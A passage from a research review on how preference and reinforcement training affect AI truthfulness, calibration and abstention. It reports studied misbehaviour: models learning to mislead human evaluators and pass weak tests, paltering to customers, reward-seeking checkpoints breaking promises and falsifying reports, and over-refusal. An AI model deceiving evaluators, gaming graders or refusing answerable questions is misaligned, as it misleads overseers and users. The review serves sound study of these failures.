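True accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from the model failing different questions. Less effort from the evaluators doesn't explain it either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

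Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and evaluators found the invented evidence more believable. The model's programs also became harder to read. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout let the evaluator find the mistake.

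The programming reward was an automatic check, so using a program as the judge doesn't prevent the problem if its tests are too easy. When Wen and colleagues used a stricter check, rewarding only truly correct answers and programs that passed every test, accuracy rose and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs grew far less. On the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure".

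### The missing story

The reading results are much weaker evidence about ordinary preference training than they first appear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the story each question was about, so the models could score only how plausible an argument sounded.

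The model in training didn't see enough of the story either. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model learned to choose one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They put the original model's accuracy with the general reward model at about 52% before training and 50% after, which is the same as random guessing.

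They then reran the general reward-model setting with the full story, a newer base model and chain-of-thought prompting. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. This suggests that when the model and the judge can both see the evidence, the model will largely learn to answer correctly. But they didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing.

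Chandna and colleagues also blame the missing text alone for the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy slipped, but their own results don't support that claim. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The older base model or the lack of chain-of-thought prompting must have contributed.

Wen's team replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that withholding the passage simulated the situation of a person with no time to check a long source. Some real supervision does have these limits, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and didn't mention either one.

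The evaluators had the full passage and still accepted more wrong answers. So the experiment shows what can happen when a reward model can judge an argument only by how it sounds, but not how often this happens when a developer gives the reward model the evidence. The programming result is less affected. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

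### Claims made without regard to the truth

A judge can also encourage statements that are vague, empty or misleading without being strictly false. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for what people say without caring whether it is true.

Their clearest experiment took place in a simulated shop. A customer asks whether a product has a certain feature, and the assistant's private information shows that it does, shows that it doesn't, or leaves the matter open. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after preference training for immediate user satisfaction:

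| What the assistant's information showed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The model hadn't simply become confused about the products. To check this, Liang and colleagues asked it about the feature in a separate multiple-choice question and took the probability of its answer as a measure of belief. They then calculated

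$$\text{Bullshit Index} = 1 - |r|$$

where r is the correlation between that belief and the claim the model made to the customer. The index is near 0 if claims follow beliefs closely and near 1 if they are unrelated. (A model that systematically stated the opposite of its beliefs would also score near 0, because a consistent liar isn't indifferent to the truth.) Preference training raised the index by 0.285. The model still had much of the relevant information but used it less when talking to customers.

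Liang and colleagues also had o3-mini label four kinds of language: empty rhetoric, weasel words (vague qualifiers such as "may help in some cases"), unverified claims, and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. An assistant palters if it praises a fund's past returns but leaves out the risks. In the shop, all four became more common after preference training, with paltering up 57.8% and unverified claims up 55.6%. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the increases were only 8% to 10%. The estimated damage to customers' choices from each paltering response also nearly doubled after training.

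Chain-of-thought prompting had a less uniform effect. Empty rhetoric and paltering increased across the models tested, by 20.9% and 11.5% respectively for GPT-4o-mini. Weasel words became less common in most models. Unverified claims rose by 16.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. This experiment changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning on chains of thought would do. Asking the assistant to serve a company's interests as well as the user's increased all four behaviors.

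These labels are weaker evidence than the shop table, where the truth was known. People who labelled responses agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). o3-mini matched the majority of people 70% to 90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of them agreed. It is probably reliable on blatant cases, but many responses are less clear. The preference training also rewarded immediate satisfaction, which is a narrower goal than most developers set.

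### Reward models prefer confidence

Some reward models score the same response higher if it claims more confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of responses in which one was known to be better, and added random confidence scores from 0 to 10. The reward models consistently scored a response higher with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 than with one of 0 to 3, whether it was the better or the worse of its pair. When the worse response had high confidence and the better one had low confidence, the reward models rated the worse response higher much more often than before.

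This is a clean demonstration because the copies differed only in the number. Whether the preference makes trained models overconfident is less clear. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO training worsened calibration, but their results are mixed. For Llama3-8B, the expected calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, partly because accuracy often rose. For Mistral-7B with direct answers, the error rose on 5 of 6 tests, but always by less than 0.02.

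The ordinary training prompts didn't ask for a confidence score, so the reward model had little stated confidence to reward. In another version of the training, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did ask for one. With the same reward model, this version gave Llama3-8B a higher calibration error than ordinary PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons. On TruthfulQA with a chain of thought, the error was 0.55, compared with 0.47 after ordinary PPO. This fits the proposed mechanism better, because the bias did the most harm when training prompts asked the model to state its confidence.

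The bias can also be corrected. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model to reward high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. Training with this corrected reward model generally lowered calibration error, with little or no loss of accuracy.

### What model judges do with a chain of thought

Language models now do much of the judging, and reading a chain of thought should in principle help them find mistakes. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* by showing ten judges either an answer alone or an answer with its reasoning. The judges had no answer key.

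The table covers answers by Qwen3-8B to 500 questions from Natural Questions, of which only 23.2% were correct. Tu and colleagues report mistakes as shares of all answers. Here they are converted to shares of the wrong answers and of the right ones:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
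| Llama 3 70B | 58% → 74% | 6% → 6% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The weaker judges became far easier to satisfy. One question was about the girl in the music video for Green Day's "21 Guns". In its chain of thought, Qwen3-8B put the song on the wrong album, then gave a coherent explanation that led to the wrong woman, and weak judges accepted it.

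Claude and DeepSeek-V3.1 became much less likely to accept wrong answers, but partly because they became more likely to reject any answer. Claude went from rejecting about one in eleven right answers to rejecting nearly half. Its verdicts still improved overall, from 75.8% to 84.0% correct, because most of the answers were wrong. However, good writing could still mislead strong judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the chains, all the judges became more likely to accept wrong answers.

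When most of the answers in a test are right, a judge can score well even if it accepts most of the wrong ones. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of GSM8K questions correctly. When the same model judged the answers, its accuracy rose from 75% to 95% once it could see the reasoning, because it then accepted 99% of all answers, including about 87% of the wrong ones.

To find out what was swaying the judges, Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into fluent chains of thought. Nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer, and false insertions strengthened the effect. The judges were therefore reacting to something other than truth. It may not have been fluency alone, because the insertions made the chains less relevant as well as less fluent.

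Another hint comes from *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark that alters steps in a reasoning chain to test whether judges detect the changes. When o4-mini detected an alteration, it tended to write that the step "does not follow". When it missed one, it tended to affirm that the step was valid without checking it. It missed more alterations in steps full of procedural words such as "substitute" and "cancel" than in steps with concrete mathematical content.

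Earlier research on critiques found that model judges also often pick the better of two responses for bad reasons, so a judge that usually agrees with people may not be checking the reasoning. A written rubric changes what the judge looks for but may not improve its ability to verify claims. For example, if the rubric rewards citing evidence, invented statistics could also earn points.

### Training a judge on convincing mistakes

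Training a judge on the kinds of mistakes that fool it is one way to strengthen it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, scored how convincing they were.

Each round began with training the verifier to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover then trained to produce solutions that the verifier would score as convincing, which had to be correct in the "helpful" role and incorrect in the "sneaky" role. A solution that scored below average got a reward of −1. For any other solution, the reward was its convincingness score if its correctness matched the role, and the negative of that score if it didn't. Solutions from both roles then went into the verifier's training data for the next round.

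Over several rounds, the prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people with limited time became better at judging its solutions. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, with one bad step among mostly sound ones. People also seemed to catch fewer of them, but that result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed.

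They also tried rewarding the prover for convincingness alone, which is closest to ordinary preference training. The prover's accuracy rose at first, then fell with further training. They ended each round when it dropped below 20%. Retraining the verifier on the resulting mistakes generally delayed the drop in later rounds.

Rewarding only correct answers gave the highest accuracy, but people with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging the results. The solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Checking only the answer rewards neither persuasive nor clear writing. The helpful prover stayed as easy to check as the original model but was less accurate than the model trained on correctness alone.

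Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. The method also needs correct answers to train the verifier, so for tasks without an answer key, a developer would have to hope that a verifier trained on mathematics also recognizes bad arguments about other subjects.

### Does training teach a model to aim for the grader's approval?

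Most of these experiments concern what a judge rewards. A model might also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader wants and provide that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in four checkpoints from one of OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs for o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

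The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned them on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Any difference in how the two copies then write code shows whose preference has more influence. The documents need to give the grader and the leadership opposite preferences because a model that read only about the grader's might assume that everyone shared it.

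Averaged over 14 coding tests, the checkpoints sided with the grader more as training went on. Their choices between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. A test of honesty gave a more striking result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

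| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and found that none explained the trend well. But the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was small or uncertain.

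The tests recorded coding style, broken promises and false reports, not factual errors. The model could choose all three behaviors, whereas it may give a wrong birthday because it hasn't learned the right one. The study therefore can't explain why the released o3 made more false claims about people than o1 did, but it suggests how training on one kind of task could affect another. If a model learns that graders reward confident answers and learns to seek their approval, it may answer confidently even when no grader is present. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether graders reward "I don't know" and comparing how often they guess on SimpleQA.

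## Can training reward accuracy and restraint together?

Training can reward accuracy and restraint together, at least in models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Small changes to the reward have taught these models to state their confidence more accurately, or to decline many questions they would have got wrong, while keeping most of the gain in accuracy. Rewards that check the facts inside a chain of thought cost far more, and it is less clear how much the checking itself reduces false answers.

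These experiments also test the proposed mechanisms if they compare the model with one that had the same training under an ordinary reward. Several papers lead instead with a comparison to the untrained model, which makes the remedy look better than it is.

### Paying for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence in each answer as a number from 0 to 1, and scored the number along with the answer. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The reward is

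$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared gap is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If it states a confidence of 0.3, its average reward is 0.09. If it claims to be certain, its average reward is 0.09 − 0.49 = −0.4. An ordinary outcome reward would average 0.3 in both cases. Under this formula, deliberately giving a worse answer would also lower the model's average reward, because with honest confidence that reward is p², where p is the chance that the answer is right.

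They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions they had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | New tasks, accuracy | New tasks, calibration error |
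|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary RLVR, prompted to analyse its uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.39 |
| RLCR, without the analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 56.5% | 0.26 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. The two middle rows show that most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than the prompt. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty helped only a little, while the RLCR model stayed much better calibrated even without that step.

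The ordinary model's accuracy and calibration error add up to 1 on both HotpotQA (0.63 + 0.37) and the new tasks (0.54 + 0.46), as they would if it claimed 100% confidence every time. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

But ordinary RLVR created little of this overconfidence. If the untrained model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence on the new tasks was about 93%, and RLVR raised it to 100%. The model was also never asked to state its confidence during RLVR training. The experiment shows that an outcome reward makes overconfidence slightly worse, and that a reward for honest confidence can correct much of it.

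RLCR doesn't make the model decline any questions. The trained model still answered 38% of the HotpotQA questions wrongly, and readers benefit only if they look at the confidence attached to each answer. On unfamiliar tasks, that confidence was still off by 21 points on average. When Damani and colleagues sampled several conflicting answers to the same question, the confidences often added up to more than 1, although at most one answer could be right.

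A model also needs more than good calibration to decide which questions to decline. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reward based on how a model's confidence compares across different questions. In its mathematics experiments, removing this cross-question term reduced performance the most, while removing the Brier term left performance largely intact.

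### How a calibration reward can backfire

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if stating one's true confidence gives the best average score. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper. For an answer given with confidence q, the logarithmic score is ln q if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong, so a wrong answer given with total confidence scores negative infinity.

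If a developer adds the logarithmic score to the ordinary reward, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated with 30% confidence, earns 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average. An answer the model knows is wrong, stated with zero confidence, earns exactly 0. The model therefore does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. This can't happen with the Brier score, because the largest calibration penalty is 1 and a right answer earns 1.

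A bounded score can still fail if correctness counts for too little. If a right answer earned only half a point, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would average −0.06, again worse than deliberate nonsense. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows the extreme case, in which correctness earns nothing. Training Qwen3-4B on the Brier score alone reduced its accuracy from 31% to 0.6%, and training on the logarithmic score alone reduced it to 0.1%. Calibration error fell below 0.01 in both cases, because a model that gives wrong answers with near-zero confidence is almost perfectly calibrated.

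*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) argues that correctness should outweigh calibration, whereas RLCR weights them equally. The p² formula gives one reason to favor this. If a model raises its chance of answering a hard question correctly from 0 to 10%, the ordinary reward rises by 0.1 but the RLCR reward rises by only 0.01, so RLCR does little to reward improvement where the model is weakest.

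### Changing the score for "I don't know"

A more direct remedy is to score abstention above a wrong answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which amounts to a fixed confidence target of 50%. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know".

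They trained on questions from CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. Here are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their "hallucination rate" is an error rate, and the last two columns follow from the others:

| Documents supplied? | Reward | Right | Wrong | Declined | Correct when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
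| No | Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| No | Two-way | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| No | Three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| Yes | Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| Yes | Two-way | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
| Yes | Three-way | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |

Without documents, the two-way reward raised accuracy by about 5 points and the error rate by 10, because the model stopped declining to answer. The same happened with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose error rate rose from 61.4% to 70.6%. These results are the most direct evidence that an outcome reward can make a model state more falsehoods about the world. The experiments that found better recall after outcome rewards measured only accuracy, and by that measure this training would have looked like a success too.

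The three-way reward is also a good test of the explanation that models guess because training rewards guessing, since the two versions of the model differed only in how abstentions were scored. Without documents, that change reduced wrong answers by 43 per 100 questions and right answers by 6. With documents, it reduced them by 29 and 8. Coverage, the share of questions a model answers, fell from 100% to about 52% without documents and 63% with them. Many users would find it irritating if a model declined about half of their questions, even if most of the withheld answers would have been wrong.

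Despite its caution, the model declined only 2.7% of questions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that was not part of the training. It got 84.6% right, slightly more than before. A model trained with R-Tuning, an older method that uses supervised fine-tuning, declined 91.3% of the GSM8K questions. The researchers had sampled 256 answers to each training question and taught that model to reply "I don't know" when none was right. Reinforcement learning may transfer better because it penalizes a model for abstaining when its other attempts succeed.

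### Why the amount of caution is hard to set

In principle, a developer could choose how cautious a model becomes by changing the score for abstaining. If that score is r, and right and wrong answers earn +1 and −1, the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values on CRAG with documents:

| Score for abstaining | Implied confidence target | Right | Wrong | Declined |
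|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the target from 25% to 50% removed 7.5 wrong answers and about 1 right answer per 100 questions. Raising it further, to 75%, removed another 3.6 wrong answers and another 6 right ones.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports a less reassuring result for abstention scores closer to −1. At exactly −1, an abstention scores the same as an error, and the trained models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly. Raising the score further, up to 0, changed coverage only within a narrow range.

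A score of −0.9 implies a confidence target of only 5%, so a model that calculated its expected reward would rarely decline to answer. The likely explanation is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so on questions the model never gets right, a tiny penalty pushes it towards abstaining as hard as a large one does. Versions of GRPO that skip this division should give finer control, which would be easy to test.

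Rewarding restraint can also go too far. If a model declines a question in all eight attempts, every reward is the same, so training doesn't correct it even if it could have answered. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* offers a theory of such collapses and notes that other teams had encountered an "abstention trap" in practice.

Another limitation of a fixed penalty is that it trains one level of caution into the model, when a doctor and a quiz player might want different levels. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains a single model to follow whatever confidence target the prompt states, and reports that this gives fine control and largely preserves general abilities. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* found no clear benefit from a similar change. Making the reward depend on the stated target raised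 the average score on TriviaQA by 0.036, but the direction of the effect varied between training runs, and the 99% interval of −0.022 to 0.084 is compatible with either a useful improvement or none.

### Declining only when every attempt fails

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rewards abstention only on questions the model can't currently solve. The model attempts each training question 16 times. If none of the attempts is right, "I don't know" earns a bonus; otherwise it earns a penalty. The model also writes a short reflection on its draft answer before giving a final one, and earns a reward when the reflection correctly judges whether the draft is right.

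They trained each part separately on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, which shows what each contributes:

| Rewards added to correctness | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 15.2% | 0.2% |
| Reflection | 85.2% | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Abstention | 84.3% | 9.2% | 6.5% |
| Both | 85.0% | 8.8% | 6.2% |

The abstention reward removed about 40% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones. Reflection barely changed the answers, but it made the model less likely to endorse a wrong draft. The paper's headline figure measures this second effect. It is a 58% to 72% reduction in a "hallucination proxy", the share of wrong drafts that the model called reliable when reflecting. Readers could easily mistake it for an equal reduction in false answers.

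Across four mathematics and common-sense tests and two base models, coverage with the full REIN method ranged from 82% to 95% and was lowest on the hard problems of MATH-500. REIN lost much less coverage than TruthRL did, but partly because the questions were easier for the models.

Huang and colleagues are unusual in measuring needless refusals. For each question the Qwen model declined, they checked whether it could find the right answer in any of 64 attempts. If so, they counted the refusal as needless, which was true of 17% to 22% of refusals. Needless refusals made up about 4% of all questions on MATH-500 and about 1% on GSM8K. This standard is strict, because a model that is right only once in 64 attempts would usually do better to decline. The opposite mistake was more common, as the model still answered 27% to 34% of the questions it had failed in all 64 attempts.

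The method works only if a model that doesn't know the answer is unlikely to guess it. On a question with four options, 16 blind guesses would include the right one 99% of the time, and the rule would then penalize "I don't know" even if the model knew nothing about the subject. Training on GSM8K avoids this problem because its answers are numbers, which a model seldom guesses by chance.

### Checking each sentence of the chain

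Scoring abstention addresses guessing, but a chain of thought that reaches the right answer by luck still earns full reward. Li and Ng proposed factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO) to fix this. A checking model compares each sentence of the chain with supplied Wikipedia passages and scores it +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the reward for the answer.

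FSPO then changes how credit is divided within an attempt. It reverses the sign of the attempt's advantage for contradicted sentences in successful attempts and for supported sentences in unsuccessful ones. For example, a contradicted sentence in an attempt with an advantage of +1.73 gets −1.73, and a supported sentence in an attempt with an advantage of −0.58 gets +0.58. In the picture question, the sentence about the invented horse would lose credit even though the final count was correct.

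They trained on 2,000 factual questions with Wikipedia passages and 8,000 mathematics problems. The table gives scores before and after, where higher is better:

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

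These gains are large, but they reflect everything the training did, including ordinary practice at answering questions in the required format. Comparing FSPO with ordinary GRPO on the same data is more informative. Li and Ng did this for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA, and also tried adding the factuality scores to the reward without reversing any signs. FSPO scored higher than both alternatives throughout training. This supports the idea that rewarding bad steps does some harm, but the evidence comes from one model and two tests, neither of which asks the model to write a factual answer in its own words.

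Supported sentences gain credit even in failed attempts, so a model could pad its chains with true sentences copied from the passages. This probably didn't happen much, because responses stayed about as long as under GRPO. Training on more factual questions didn't always help. Accuracy on MATH-500 dropped when the number of these questions rose to 8,000, and scores on HaluEval-QA improved only up to 2,000.

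### Is it the fact-checking that helps?

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) also checks the chain of thought, but it scores abstention as well. GPT-4o-mini splits the chain into single facts and compares each with a knowledge base, and the model is rewarded according to the share of facts that the knowledge base supports. The model also gets +2 for a right answer, +1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so on those scores alone it should answer when it is more than two thirds sure. It gets a small reward for correct formatting too.

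After training, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's error rate on 300 SimpleQA questions fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, while its refusal rate rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The number of correct answers was 5 both times, so all of the improvement came from declining more often, which is sensible for a model that can answer so few questions correctly.

Ren and colleagues credit the supervision of the reasoning process. Their own ablation points to the reward for declining:

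| Rewards used besides formatting | SimpleQA, wrong | SimpleQA, declined | Chinese SimpleQA, wrong | Chinese SimpleQA, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 24.0% | 74.3% | 20.0% |
| Facts in the chain | 80.7% | 17.3% | 75.3% | 17.3% |
| Answers and refusals | 60.7% | 37.3% | 41.0% | 55.0% |
| All | 57.7% | 40.7% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| All, but declining scores −1 | 78.7% | 20.3% | 84.3% | 8.7% |

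Rewarding true facts by itself slightly increased the number of wrong answers. Adding this reward to the one for answers and refusals made no clear difference in English, where the 3-point difference is within the noise for 300 questions, and made the Chinese results considerably worse. Changing the score for declining from +1 to −1 eliminated the improvement. In that run, refusals rose at first because the model was avoiding the penalty for errors, then fell as it learned that guessing sometimes earned a reward.

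The fact reward may have performed poorly because a chain with no checkable facts scores zero on it. A model that says little and declines to answer therefore scores lower than one that recites true background and then guesses. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes the same problem in mathematics. Its partial-credit scheme gave the model at least 0.10 for any readable attempt at a counterexample and penalized abstaining by 0.20. The model trained this way abstained 2% of the time, compared with 10% for one trained without partial credit.

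Ren and colleagues also ran TruthRL, which checks only answers, on the same models. Averaged over five samples per question, the SimpleQA error rate for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was 50.7% with TruthRL and 48.3% with KnowRL. The gap was larger for Skywork-OR1-7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, at 49.1% with TruthRL and 40.2% with KnowRL, but TruthRL did better when the test used one sample per question. Checking the facts in a chain may still be worthwhile for people who read it, but the score for "I don't know" seems to matter more for reducing false answers.

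The fact reward's one good effect was on reasoning rather than restraint. Used on its own, it gave the best score in the ablation on GPQA's science questions, 47.5% against 39.4% with formatting alone.

### Saying less, or changing the subject

Abstention is a poor fit for long answers, because declining to write a biography with 30 true claims and 20 false ones would lose the true ones too. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write long answers with fewer false claims. They first tested existing models on six sets of open-ended questions. Evidence from web searches supported 45% of DeepSeek-R1's claims, compared with 55% of V3's, and 38% of QwQ-32B's, compared with 51% for its non-reasoning counterpart. The usual limits on comparing released models apply, but the gaps appeared on all six sets.

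The obvious reward is the share of claims that a search can support, which a model can raise by making fewer claims, since one safe statement scores as well as fifty correct ones. If the reward also counts the number of supported claims, the model can add true facts that don't answer the question. When the researchers asked an early version who Leon Wildes was, it identified him as an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many true facts about immigration law.

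Their final reward has three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

F is the number of supported claims, T is the total, and λ and μ set the weights. A language model judges whether the answer is better than the original model's. The +1 in the first part is meant to avoid dividing by zero, according to the paper, but it also discourages very short answers. One supported claim out of one scores 0.5, while fifty out of fifty score 0.98.

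The following table shows the effect of each part on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's:

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy of claims | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
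| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

GPT-4o rated the answers from the version with the best factual scores lowest, because that version filled them with true but irrelevant statements. Rewarding relevance instead of detail fixed this, but the share of supported claims fell from 74.5% to 68.1%. The resulting model still wrote out a long chain of thought, and it made more supported claims than the original model and about half as many unsupported ones. Reinforcement learning with a chain of thought therefore doesn't have to make long answers less factual. The paper doesn't compare this with an ordinary outcome reward on the same questions, so it doesn't show how much harm such a reward would have done.

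### What the checking costs

Most of the researchers behind TruthRL and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* worked at Meta, but both teams trained open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and neither paper describes the rewards used to train a product. Cost is one reason a developer might adopt the first kind of reward more readily than the second. RLCR and TruthRL need only questions with known answers and a way to recognise "I don't know", so they add little to the cost of ordinary RLVR.

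Checking facts during training requires a trusted source and a second model that runs throughout. Chen and colleagues started with a standard tool that took about two minutes to check one answer. They reduced this to under five seconds by running eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 high-end processors, almost as many as the 40 they used for the training itself. FSPO avoids web searches but works only on questions that come with relevant passages. Sun and colleagues tried rewarding steps according to the model's internal activity, which requires no source, and report better accuracy than with ordinary GRPO. However, their signal measures how much a prediction changes between layers, and it can change just as much when the model's belief is false as when it is true.

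The model also learns from the checker's mistakes. If FSPO's checker wrongly marks a true sentence as contradicted, training discourages that sentence as strongly as it should have encouraged it. Any method that penalizes unsupported claims is especially likely to penalize rare but true facts, because a search may find no evidence for them. Chen and colleagues used different models for checking during training and for the final evaluation, which guards against some quirks of a single model, but both checks extracted claims and searched the web in the same way. They did not have people verify the results, citing an earlier cost estimate of $4 per answer.
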